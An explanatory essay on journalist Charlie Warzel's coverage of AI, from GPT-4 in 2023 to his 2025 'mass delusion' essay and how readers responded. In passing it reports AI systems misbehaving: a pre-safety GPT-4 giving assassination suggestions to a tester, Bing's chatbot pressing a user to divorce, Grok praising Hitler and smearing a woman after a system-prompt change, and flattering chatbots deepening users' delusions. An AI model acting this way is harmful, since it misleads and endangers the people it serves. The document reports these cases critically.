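# Charlie Warzel's view of AI, from GPT-4 to "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event" and after

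## Warzel's background and his March 2023 essay on GPT-4

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who writes about technology for The Atlantic and runs Galaxy Brain, which he started as a newsletter in 2021. Since 2023 much of his work has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. His March 2023 essay "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?" already contains much of the scepticism of "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event", from August 2025. The titles alone suggest a bigger change of mind, from fear of a powerful technology to a belief that it was mostly a fantasy.

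Warzel covered social media before he wrote about AI. He worked as a researcher at NBC News, covered digital media for the advertising magazine Adweek, and then moved to BuzzFeed News, where editors assigned him to technology. He told Brad Esposito in *Maybe the kind of reform that we want comes from creators being like, "I'm done"* (2021) that his first story about how platforms shape behaviour was in 2013. He had looked into why Facebook showed people how many users liked a post but never how many saw it. A post might reach 100,000 people and get nine likes. The story annoyed Facebook, and Warzel spoke to the head engineer of its News Feed about what the company chose to prioritise. He concluded that platforms are not neutral and that their engineers build them to provoke certain behaviour. He then spent years reporting on harassment, the online far right and disinformation. Around 2017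 or 2018, he said, he began to think that people should not "be connected at this scale".

The New York Times hired Warzel for its Opinion section in March 2019, according to a staff memo printed in *BuzzFeed tech reporter Warzel to join NY Times opinion page* (Roush, 2019). There he co-wrote "One Nation Tracked", a seven-part investigation of smartphone location tracking that made him a finalist for a 2020 Livingston Award, according to his publisher's author page (Penguin Random House, *Charlie Warzel*). He left in spring 2021 to write Galaxy Brain on Substack, became a contributing writer at The Atlantic that November, and became a staff writer there a year later. An editor's note to staff praised his ability to "cut through the Silicon Valley hype" (Editor & Publisher, *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer*). *The Atlantic hires Warzel to cover tech* (Roush, 2022)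 reported the hire on 23 November and gave his first day as the following Monday, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By then Warzel had already been criticised for using AI himself. In August 2022 he illustrated a newsletter about the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones with a cartoonish portrait made in Midjourney, an image generator. Artists on Twitter were appalled that a famous magazine would use a computer instead of paying an illustrator. The Decoder's *Artists and designers protest against AI-generated graphics* reports that their protests drew tens of thousands of likes. Daily Maverick's *Art-ificial Intelligence* pointed out that The Economist had used Midjourney for a cover in June without much outrage. Warzel explained that the choice was his alone and that he would otherwise have used a stock photograph, so no illustrator had lost a commission. He still apologised. He wrote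 that he had not thought about the ethics, and that he now had questions about the art that such companies feed into their tools without paying or naming the artists. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted on his blog, Warzel said he would stop illustrating the newsletter this way, partly because he worried about helping to set a precedent.

### What GPT-4 was

OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write. OpenAI released its next and stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Microsoft had been running an early version in its Bing search engine since February, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had published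 a long conversation with Bing's chatbot, which made romantic advances and suggested that he divorce his wife.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents a model that takes images as well as text and outperforms GPT-3.5, which still powered the free ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Human raters who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The most widely repeated result came from a simulated bar exam, on which OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Gains on other exams were less consistent. Both models got 2 out of 5 on each of the two Advanced Placement (AP) English exams, which American students take in high school. GPT-4 got the 5 in AP Art History that Warzel mentions in his essay, but GPT-3.5 had also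 got a 5.

Anyone alarmed by GPT-4's bar exam figure in March 2023 was reacting to an inflated number. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces the figure to score charts from a February sitting, when most test-takers have already failed the exam in July. Among first-time takers, GPT-4 would have scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it would have been in the bottom half. GPT-4 still scored far above GPT-3.5, which the same method puts at about the 2nd percentile.

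OpenAI acknowledged some weaknesses in GPT-4, which still produced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and did not learn from experience. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, credits the release with setting an industry pattern of presenting benchmark scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. But OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the model itself. It withheld the size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had many exam results but very little information to help interpret them. Microsoft researchers with early access thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose exact definition is disputed but which broadly means a machine that matches human thinking across all kinds of tasks.

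### "Radical uncertainty"

Warzel published "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?" within days of GPT-4's release. He complains of nonstop hype and calls the AI future a mirage. He takes the phrase that best sums up his position, "radical uncertainty", from the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. Labenz had more reason for unease than most, because OpenAI had hired him to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release, and he had obtained suggestions for assassinating people on a list from the model before its safety training.

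What exactly was uncertain? An engineer whom Warzel leaves anonymous told him how little anyone knows about how these models work. To a newcomer this sounds absurd, since engineers built the things. OpenAI's own report shows how both can be true. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company forecast how good it would be at predicting text, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to much smaller models, some trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and its forecast of GPT-4's loss was very accurate. A similar method successfully predicted the share of short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve.

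A model's loss, however, does not show which abilities it will have. OpenAI gives the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome points the other way. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cites this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. The engineer's remark to Warzel was therefore reasonable, since the builders could say in advance roughly how well the model would predict text, but much less about what it would be able to do or by what internal steps.

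Warzel next considers whether such a model understands anything, drawing on Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe two factions. One sees real if limited understanding in LLMs and expects more of it as the models grow. The other holds that training on text alone teaches the form of language but none of its meaning; an LLM can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one. On this second view, people who sense a mind in the machine are experiencing the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled its users into thinking it understood them.

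Test scores do not settle whether language models understand, as an example from Mitchell and Krakauer shows. An earlier model called BERT came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the test to remove those clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. A much larger model could use much subtler clues that no human examiner would notice, so an exam that measures understanding in people may measure something else in a machine. This is a reason to be careful with all of GPT-4's exam results, and it is separate from the problem with the bar exam percentile.

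Warzel illustrates the division among experts with a survey of 480 language researchers, who split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. The numbers come from Mitchell and Krakauer, and they are slightly off. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) collected 480 completed questionnaires but reports results only for the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion. Americans made up 58% of the sample, and 61% of them agreed that such a model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. A more representative group might well have come out below half.

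Warzel reports the survey's even split correctly, but the wording of the statement matters more than the count. It said that some model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and the organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so respondents were not judging GPT-4. When asked about models that learn from images and other data as well as text, 67% agreed. That result is more relevant to GPT-4, which takes images as well as text.

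Experts continued to disagree afterwards. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several fields and found that 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. This doesn't show a drop from 51%, because calling today's systems intelligent is a stronger claim than saying that some future one could understand. The commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) defends the claim in its title against the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without meaning anything by them. It questions whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all too credulous to tell parroting from competent language. Popularity is a weak argument, given the Eliza effect. Still, Warzel was right to treat the question as open in 2023, and it remained open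 two years later.

### How alarmed he was

The darkest material in the essay is an exchange with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a comparison with Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where physicists built the first atomic bombs. The comparison works as an image of clever people hurrying towards something they may regret, but it fits less well with what the builders knew. The physicists had a theory of the chain reaction and were working towards one intended effect, while the makers of GPT-4 could predict the model's loss but were surprised by some of what it could do. Warzel was not alone in associating AI with nuclear weapons. In the survey he quotes, by Michael and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted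 a milder wording.

Warzel writes that he does not think LLMs will kill us, but admits that he cannot judge what later systems could do. So he was never a "doomer", someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. His essay seems mild compared with the open letter that Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed before the end of the month, which called for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. He was not a "booster" either, someone who promotes AI as a revolution that is certain and close, since boosters supplied much of the hype that was wearing him out.

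The position that nobody knows what will happen is hard to prove wrong, because "radical uncertainty" is compatible with both a catastrophe and an anticlimax. One could criticise it as too safe, but the defence is that it was accurate in March 2023, and that the companies had withheld much of the information that might have reduced the uncertainty.

He sounded more cheerful on the podcast Plain English, in an episode released a week after GPT-4. The host, Derek Thompson, also of The Atlantic, introduced him as "a bard of uncertainty". In the excerpt published with Thompson's *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine*, Warzel talks mostly about dull, practical uses: Slack summarising long threads, Salesforce adding the model to its customer-management software, and the consultancy Bain working with OpenAI for clients such as Coca-Cola. He thought most people would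 meet the technology through their jobs and might not notice. His favourite example was a user who gave GPT-4 a notional $100 and let it make the decisions for a new business, including its website and logo. Warzel concluded that people should stop treating the software as a source of single answers and get it to take steps and make connections for them. He added that it makes its inferences "right or wrong".

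### His guesses for the months ahead

The essay's predictions are as down-to-earth as the podcast, and none of them depends on whether a model understands language. Warzel guessed that in the following months call-centre workers would lose their jobs to chatbots, copyright holders would sue, AI would appear in office software, and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) would spread.

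In the week of GPT-4's release, Google and Microsoft both announced that they were adding generative AI to their workplace programs. Warzel discussed the announcements with Thompson a few days later, so what he said about office software hardly counts as a prediction.

He was right about the direction of the copyright dispute, which was still growing well after the period he had in mind. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the company whose tool had got Warzel into trouble three years earlier. Willison called the case "a big one" and noted how easy it is to show that Midjourney will produce protected characters such as Darth Vader.

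Deepfakes also came, and Warzel covered them. In January 2026 he discussed Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in the PBS interview *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). Users were getting Grok to "undress" people in photographs and spreading the results on X. According to the podcast summary *Can we save the internet*, Warzel complained that X's distribution system had greatly amplified something that used to be on the fringes of the internet, and that the people who could have stopped it showed no urgency. Apart from the chatbot's role, he had been making the same argument about platforms since he was at BuzzFeed.

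The guess about call centres is the hardest to judge. Support work was an obvious early use for a chatbot, but a company that cuts its support staff may also be moving the work abroad or saving money. Companies also have a reason to credit AI, since that sounds better to investors than either of those explanations.

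## His essays on OpenAI, industry promises and slop, 2023 to mid-2025

In March 2023 Warzel mostly asked what GPT-4 was and what its successors might become. Over the next two years his main subject became how companies talk about AI, and by mid-2025 he was writing about the people who sell these models, what they promise, and what they do without asking anyone. He was still uncertain about the technology but had come to think the companies profit from such uncertainty.

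### Inside OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who got the job back within days. Before his return, Warzel and Karen Hao, a journalist working on a book about AI, published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI". They drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, which later spoke to Hao.

The article describes a long quarrel over speed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more commercial products. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worried that the company was losing sight of its mission to create AGI that benefits people. The company's structure made such a quarrel likely, because a board with a duty to the mission controlled a business that needed investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its leaders added a for-profit arm when they realised how much money the computing would take, according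 to the Columbia Journalism Review.

In his March essay, Warzel had relied on an anonymous engineer and an outside tester for his sense that GPT-4 was unsettling. In the later article, he and Hao reported that many members of OpenAI's alignment team, which tries to make models follow instructions and avoid falsehoods and abuse, had been uncomfortable with how quickly the company launched GPT-4. They thought their safety work on it was insufficient.

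Ten people are a small part of a company with hundreds of employees, and those who talk to reporters during a crisis may be unusually unhappy. Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, his blog's links for that day, thought the reporting strongly supported the theory that the firing came from disagreements about commercial speed and safety. The board itself said that Altman had not been consistently candid with its members. The article is better evidence that the company was divided than of why the board acted when it did.

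### Scarlett Johansson's voice

Warzel's *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (2024) came out of a dispute over an AI voice. In May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which had a spoken assistant, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said that Altman had asked to license her voice nine months earlier, that she had refused, and that he had tried again two days before the presentation. On the day of the release, Altman posted the word "Her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant.

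Warzel then turns from the voice to the data behind all generative AI. Companies train their models on material from the internet, generally without its creators' consent. When creators object, the companies imply that the technology is too important to wait for permission. OpenAI's stated goal is AGI, which it expects to transform the economy, science and medicine, and a promise that large makes complaints about copyright seem petty.

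His best evidence is a video in which OpenAI employees discuss machines taking people's jobs. One of them, the engineer Jeff Wu, calls it "deeply unfair" that a small group can do this and says that nobody can stop them right now. Warzel takes this as the company's unvarnished logic and reduces Wu's advice to getting on board, which makes him sound like a conqueror. But Wu sounds worried, and he suggested raising awareness and getting governments to care before he suggested joining OpenAI.

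The facts of the dispute also turned out to be less damning than they first looked. Altman said OpenAI had cast Sky's actor before approaching Johansson (Fortune, 2024). The Washington Post's later reporting supported this account, according to its opinion piece *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, which still rejected the idea that the likeness was a coincidence. Warzel had been careful to write that the accusations would validate people's suspicions "if true". If OpenAI hired another actor, Altman still asked Johansson, was refused, and released a similar voice anyway. That shows some disregard for her wishes, but it is weaker support for a theory about taking people's work without consent than a cloned voice would have been.

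He was more cautious in conversation a few days later. In NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024), he distinguished generative AI's existing uses, such as help with coding or writing a paper, from the transformative intelligence the companies hoped to build. He called the existing uses "still somewhat small". Believing in the transformative intelligence meant taking the companies' word that it was close, or even possible. People might be overhyping the technology, he said, or the breakthroughs might continue. This is the "radical uncertainty" of 2023, with the added point that the people best placed to reduce it have something to sell. He thought that successful lawsuits over likeness or copyright might slow the industry a little, but that only the pace of innovation could really slow it.

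### The Atlantic's own deal with OpenAI

In the Johansson essay, an unnamed tech executive compares publishers' licensing agreements with AI companies to a hostage situation. The executive argues that the companies will scrape the articles anyway, so publishers may as well take a small fee. On 29 May 2024, eight days after the essay appeared, The Atlantic announced its own partnership with OpenAI, which allows ChatGPT to draw on the magazine's articles with credit and links. The magazine usually discloses this corporate partnership in a short note in its articles about OpenAI.

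The Atlantic was one of many publishers accepting money and a promise of promotion in chatbots' answers, while some others were suing AI developers, according to Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024). The same commentary cites a prediction that search engines would send websites 25% less traffic within two years, which helps to explain why publishers signed. Warzel's employer now had a financial tie to the company he criticised most often, but the deal did not appear to soften his criticism. Less than two months later, he asked whether a company with OpenAI's leaks and governance problems should have any part in health care.

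### Promises as a matter of faith

He asked because Altman and the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington had announced a company called Thrive AI Health. In an article for Time, they promised a "hyper-personalized AI health coach", a chatbot that would use people's health data to nudge them towards better habits. They expected it to lower the cost of health care and significantly reduce the effects of chronic disease worldwide, and they compared it to the New Deal. Their examples were more modest, such as reminding a busy diabetic to take medication or suggesting water with lemon in place of the third soda of the afternoon. They had no app to show and gave no launch date.

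Warzel interviewed both founders for *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, which appeared that July. As evidence, Altman mentioned people who had typed their symptoms into ChatGPT, received a suggestion, taken a test and been treated. He had also read accounts on Reddit by people who told a language model things they could not tell a friend. Huffington pointed to the billions of health searches that people make on Google every day. All of this shows demand, but not that the coach's advice would be accurate or that accurate advice would change what people eat.

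When asked about hallucinations, the founders said that models had become much better, and that a coach limited to habits and trained on peer-reviewed science could make good recommendations. That design is sensible, but it was untested because nobody had built it yet. Neither founder could tell Warzel whether the product would be a smartwatch app, a chatbot or a voice assistant. When he asked what would happen if an employer used the data against its staff, Altman suggested that society might one day create an "AI privilege" similar to doctor-patient confidentiality.

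Warzel draws a general argument from the interview. People judge an AI product partly by what it does now and partly by what it seems to foreshadow, so its makers can dismiss any invented fact or badly drawn hand as a flaw that the next version will fix. An unbuilt product is even easier to defend, because it has no faults to point at. The companies therefore ask for belief instead of showing results, and those who stand to profit gain leverage from that belief whether or not the results ever come. He adds that such an industry can keep changing its targets.

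The industry has a stronger reply than the one Altman and Huffington gave, which is that its forecasts extend a measured trend. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's loss can be rearranged as

L(C) − c = aC^b

The left side is the part of the model's prediction error that more computing power can remove. Because b is negative, this part shrinks as computing power C grows, and every tenfold increase in C multiplies it by the same number, 10^b. GPT-4 had matched the curve's prediction, so expecting the same of the next model is ordinary extrapolation. This forecast is a poor example of faith because it would be publicly disproved if the next model missed the curve.

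Warzel devotes about one sentence to this reasoning. He quotes a slogan he attributes to Sutskever, that the models "just want to learn", and explains it as the belief that enough money, computing power and data will produce ever more impressive inferences. He notes that many people strongly disagree that this leads to actual intelligence. He also admits, in parentheses, that many models had improved. They kept improving after 2024, so "faith" was the wrong word for the industry's central technical forecast.

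It was a fair word for Thrive. The curve predicts a model's loss but not its abilities, let alone whether insurers will get hold of people's health records or whether phone reminders will improve anyone's diabetes. Altman and Huffington's promises depended on questions like the last two, and they had very little evidence on them.

Thrive was also an easy target. Warzel calls it emblematic of the moment because it was "nothing", but OpenAI had real products by then. If he had chosen ChatGPT, he would have had to weigh its faults against the benefits its many users reported. He seems aware of the problem, since he asks whether he is reflexively dismissing an earnest effort or recognising the hype that comes near the end of a tech bubble. He leaves the question open, and one outcome he imagines is a modest feature that sends people the occasional recipe.

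### Slop

Warzel's complaint about slop doesn't depend on any prediction about AI. Slop is AI-made text, images or video that people publish in bulk with little care for quality or truth, and by the summer of 2024 it had become part of a presidential campaign. Before the Democratic convention in Chicago, Donald Trump posted a fake picture of someone resembling his opponent, Kamala Harris, addressing what looked like a communist rally. He had already shared a fake video of himself dancing with Elon Musk, and AP's *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement* presents the Swift images as the latest in a series. Warzel's essay that August was titled "The MAGA Aesthetic Is AI Slop", using the abbreviation of Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again".

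In his March 2023 essay, Warzel expected the spread of deepfakes, which work by convincing people. A fake picture of Harris at a communist rally can work as an insult or a joke even if nobody believes it. A writer in the New Statesman (2025) admits to laughing at AI videos of Queen Elizabeth getting a haircut, and argues that the incongruity that makes slop funny also makes it useful to the far right. Better detection software would do little about this, since many viewers already know the pictures are fake.

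Slop is also easy to disown. Trump told Fox Business that he knew nothing about the Swift images except that "somebody else generated them". He typically reshares pictures made by supporters, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Supporters can make any number of images at very little cost, he can choose the ones he likes, and if one causes trouble he can blame its maker. He kept sharing AI-generated images after the campaign. The New York Times counted at least 62 AI-generated images or videos that he had shared on Truth Social since late 2022, according to the New Statesman. In one, he flies a fighter jet and drops excrement on protesters.

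Cheap images also have a respectable defence. In *The Meme Is the Message*, a study based on 239,526 Instagram images, Chang, Chen and colleagues observe that the cost of producing visual material keeps some citizens out of political debate and that generative AI lowers it. This helps people with no money or training in design, but it does much less to excuse a former president who already had a huge audience. The count of 62 posts measures how often Trump used the technology, not whether it changed any votes. The harm that is easiest to establish is to people such as Swift, whose likeness was used for a campaign she had not endorsed. Image generators could already do that in 2024, and it would still matter if they never improved again. Warzel knew how tempting the tools were because he had used one to illustrate his newsletter in 2022.

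### Grok

In July 2025 Warzel and his colleague Matteo Wong covered the failure of Grok, X's chatbot, for The Atlantic. The story combined Warzel's interest in models that nobody fully understands with his older interest in the people who run platforms. Musk announced on a Friday that his company had significantly improved Grok. By the following Tuesday it was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. According to Futurism, Warzel and Wong traced the episode to a new instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate.

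In an interview with NPR (2025), Warzel said that the makers of a model know roughly what they trained it on and what instructions they gave it, but not how it interprets those instructions. He called the instruction given to Grok "anodyne", since nothing in it told Grok to praise Hitler. He had taken a similar argument from the anonymous engineer in 2023, but now he could point to a public failure. He also blamed Musk, who had reinstated the accounts of white nationalists and allowed more hate speech on X. Grok drew on posts from the platform, and Warzel thought its output gave a snapshot of them.

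The explanation from xAI, Musk's AI company, fits Warzel's second point better than his first. xAI apologised and blamed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message. An outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, The Decoder reported. If that is right, the result was less mysterious than Warzel suggested, because xAI had told Grok to imitate the posts around it and some of those posts were neo-Nazi. xAI had a reason to prefer this account, since deleting a line of instructions is much easier than retraining a model. Even on this account, xAI released the update to a huge number of people without finding out what it would do.

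## The August 2025 essay "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event" and its reception

Warzel mentions Grok's "MechaHitler" episode again, as one oddity among many, in *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025), which The Atlantic published on 18 August 2025. The essay begins with an interview he had watched online, in which Jim Acosta, formerly of CNN, talked to an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had cooperated in building the chatbot, which drew on his writing and on home videos and was meant to campaign for gun control. The animation was stiff, and the voice spoke too fast and shrieked when it was meant to sound excited. The chatbot's answers read like a press release, but Acosta treated the conversation as an ordinary interview.

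Warzel was disgusted with Acosta and angry with the companies whose products make such things possible, but he couldn't bring himself to judge the parents. Oliver's mother talks to the chatbot for hours and loves to hear it say "I love you, Mommy". The father's remark that his son would start having followers alarmed Warzel. Viewers on the live chat did not know what to feel either. Warzel calls this mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence the defining emotion of the generative AI era. He argues that one of the technology's lasting cultural effects is to make people feel that they are losing their minds.

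His evidence for this is mostly his own reaction and some conversations he overheard. A man selling produce at a farmers' market jokes that AI can't grow blueberries, and a woman at an airport has asked ChatGPT about makeup. Warzel thinks most of these people sound resigned. He also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That result shows disapproval, which is different from disorientation, and many workers in the same poll felt secure in their own jobs.

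### From "psychosis-as-a-service" to the economy

Warzel blames much of the confusion on how the industry talks. Oliver's father told Acosta that any Silicon Valley tech person would call this "just the beginning", and Warzel hears the phrase everywhere. The investor Marc Andreessen shares posts predicting that the value of labour will collapse within a few years. Someone who believed this might reasonably quit their job and build a bunker. Warzel calls what the industry offers such people "psychosis-as-a-service", a play on "software as a service", the term for programs that customers rent.

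Warzel then turns to psychosis in a more literal sense. Some people have had delusional breakdowns, or been committed to psychiatric care against their will, after forming relationships with chatbots. He points to flattering models that present falsehoods as true and imitate human conversation so well that vulnerable users believe they have a relationship with someone. He mentions the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI but admits that its members may not be typical.

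Young people often worry about AI's effect on work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and a month later Marc Benioff of Salesforce suggested that AI was doing up to half of his company's work. Researchers still disagreed about whether AI was affecting employment at all. Warzel doesn't say whether Amodei and Benioff were right, but he argues that the fear already has consequences of its own.

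Warzel is interested in Sam Altman because Altman seemed to be hedging. In a June blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and close to digital superintelligence. But he also wrote that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Warzel suggests that Altman may have been reassuring nervous customers, or may have seen that progress was running into limits.

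OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Warzel thought the launch favoured the second explanation. Altman had promised PhD-level intelligence on any topic. Early users found invented facts, simple arithmetic mistakes and failures of basic reasoning, and some devoted users of the older models grieved at losing them. Warzel calls the examples anecdotal but still concludes that GPT-5 "seems like an admission that superintelligence is still just a concept", partly because Altman had so heavily emphasised usability and design. This inference is weak, because a company with hundreds of millions of customers has good reason to care about design however its research is going.

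Shortly before the launch, Altman had told the comedian Theo Von that data centres might one day cover much of the world, or go into space as part of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy. "We're stumbling through this," he added. Warzel calls this vision an idle daydream and asks what someone driving to the grocery store is supposed to make of it.

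Daydreams like this were also driving investment. Warzel cites a Wall Street Journal report that the biggest technology companies had spent more than $100 billion on capital projects in recent months, enough to act as a private stimulus programme for the American economy. If these investments failed, their concentration in one sector could cause a financial crisis. This is the strongest part of the essay, because the companies had already spent the money and the financial risk existed whether or not anyone believed in AGI.

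### "Good enough"

Warzel makes his own proposal only near the end of the essay. He thinks it is a mistake to discuss AI on its builders' terms, always as something about to happen, and asks what would follow if generative AI is "just good enough", useful to many people without ever becoming revolutionary. Schools might still stop working as students let chatbots think for them, without the promised cancer cures in return. In what Warzel calls the real doomer scenario, people pollute the internet and the planet, and reorganise the economy and geopolitics, for a technology that never comes close to its grandest promises.

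Warzel phrases nearly all of this as questions beginning "what if", except for one technical claim. After saying that the models do not think, he sees "little compelling evidence" that they will evolve unless research makes a "quantum" leap.

If Warzel meant that models would not evolve into minds, no benchmark could prove him wrong, because researchers do not agree on what counts as a mind. If he meant that they would not become much more capable, the claim was already weak when he published it. A month earlier, a Google DeepMind model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Warzel does not mention that result, and his evidence of a slowdown is GPT-5's blunders and Altman's change of tone.

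Much of the scenario would still hold if the claim were false. Even if chatbots improved, students could stop thinking for themselves, and the data centres would use the same electricity. But Warzel's judgement that all this would be a waste depends on the models staying roughly as they are.

### Who is deluded?

Warzel describes three different problems, although his title suggests a single delusion. People who fall in love with a chatbot, or come to believe it has revealed a secret to them, are deluded in the ordinary sense, because they hold false beliefs about what they are talking to. There may not be many of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to become far more powerful and dangerous, wrote that week in *AI #130: Talking Past the Sale* that people "going various forms of crazy" was a growing problem whose impact was probably not very large yet.

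The bewildered public is a much larger group, and "delusion" describes it poorly. Someone who watches the Acosta interview and wonders who thought it was a good idea is not mistaken about anything. The essay's subtitle, about people who feel they're "losing it", fits this group better than the title does.

The last delusion is that of a society that stakes its economy and schools on promises that may not come true. This is the one that would justify the word "mass", and Warzel states it conditionally. If the technology stays merely good enough, the result would be a tragedy and "the product of a mass delusion". The headline omits that condition, but Warzel may not have written it, since editors often write magazine headlines. Still, in his final sentence he calls this scenario "the only one that doesn't sound all that insane", which comes close to saying he expects it.

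### Compared with March 2023

Much of the essay could have appeared in "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?", since Warzel was already tired of nonstop hype in 2023 and already called the AI future a mirage. He also still found the technology useful in certain contexts, and his examples remained modest. On Derek Thompson's podcast in 2023 he had talked about summaries of Slack threads; in 2025 he mentioned summaries of long PDFs, study guides and help with coding. By then, some of what he had guessed at in 2023 had become ordinary, with AI-made songs and videos collecting millions of plays.

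In 2023 Warzel left open whether a text-trained model could ever understand language, but in the 2025 essay he writes that the models "don't think—they predict and arrange tokens of language" (tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes). No research had settled the question by then. His description of the mechanism is correct but incomplete, and it was equally true of GPT-4, which had left him unsure whether such models could understand language.

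He had also become more doubtful about what later models would do. In 2023, his "radical uncertainty" covered both catastrophe and anticlimax. By August 2025, he thought anticlimax was the most likely outcome and would expect something else only after a research breakthrough.

The outcome he feared also changed. His 2023 comparison with Los Alamos was about people who succeed in building something terrible. In the "good enough" scenario, the builders fail after everyone else has already made sacrifices for the attempt. He had never predicted extinction, so he had no such prediction to retract, but his worry had shifted from the technology's power to how much people would sacrifice for a technology without that power.

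### Sympathetic readers

The essay came out during a bad fortnight for AI's reputation. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport had just published an article in The New Yorker, and on his own site, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether current AI is "basically as good as it's going to be for a while", a question very close to Warzel's.

*"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), a newsletter issue from the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, presents the headline as a sign that others were catching up with the podcast's hosts, who had been attacking AI marketing for years. It shows the headline beside a Los Angeles Times column predicting a crash, a New York Times report on a sell-off of AI stocks, and an Axios story about investors' alarm at an MIT study. According to the newsletter, the study found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot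 projects were bringing in no return. The newsletter does not discuss Warzel's argument, and did not need to, because the appearance of such a headline in The Atlantic was enough to support its point.

A blogger on the site Yewknee, who is "Pro AI" in general, engaged with the essay more closely in a post that reused its title, *Ai Is A Mass-delusion Event* (2025). The blogger praised Warzel for putting many people's concerns eloquently, but regretted that everyone, not only Warzel, treated LLMs and AI as the same thing. In the blogger's view, LLMs might be hitting a ceiling while AI in general still had a lot of room to grow. This is a fair objection to the headline. It matters less to the "good enough" passage, which is about generative AI and the models behind it, although Warzel does ignore the possibility that another kind of AI might deliver what LLMs do not.

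The same blogger wanted a way to hold companies accountable for "the Good Enough issue", meaning their habit of forcing unreliable answers on the public. Warzel used "good enough" to describe a different worry, that the technology would stop at a useful but unrevolutionary level, and a company could fix every wrong answer without changing that.

Others mostly shared the essay. Deric Bownds (2025) recommended it on his blog on 27 August and reprinted the "good enough" passage without comment. He also recommended a piece by Kyla Scanlon, whose idea of an "End of Predictable Progress" for young people Warzel had used. The podcast People vs Algorithms, in *Getting Mad At Toasters*, took the essay as its starting point, calling it "a sober reframing" of where AI stood. A guest called LLMs "average engines" that were good at language and terrible at judgement.

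An article on the blog of Praxis Psychologie Berlin, a psychology practice, omits Warzel's "what if" and presents him as arguing that people are in a collective frenzy and can barely tell facts from promises and hallucinations. A reader who saw only Warzel's headline could easily get the same idea.

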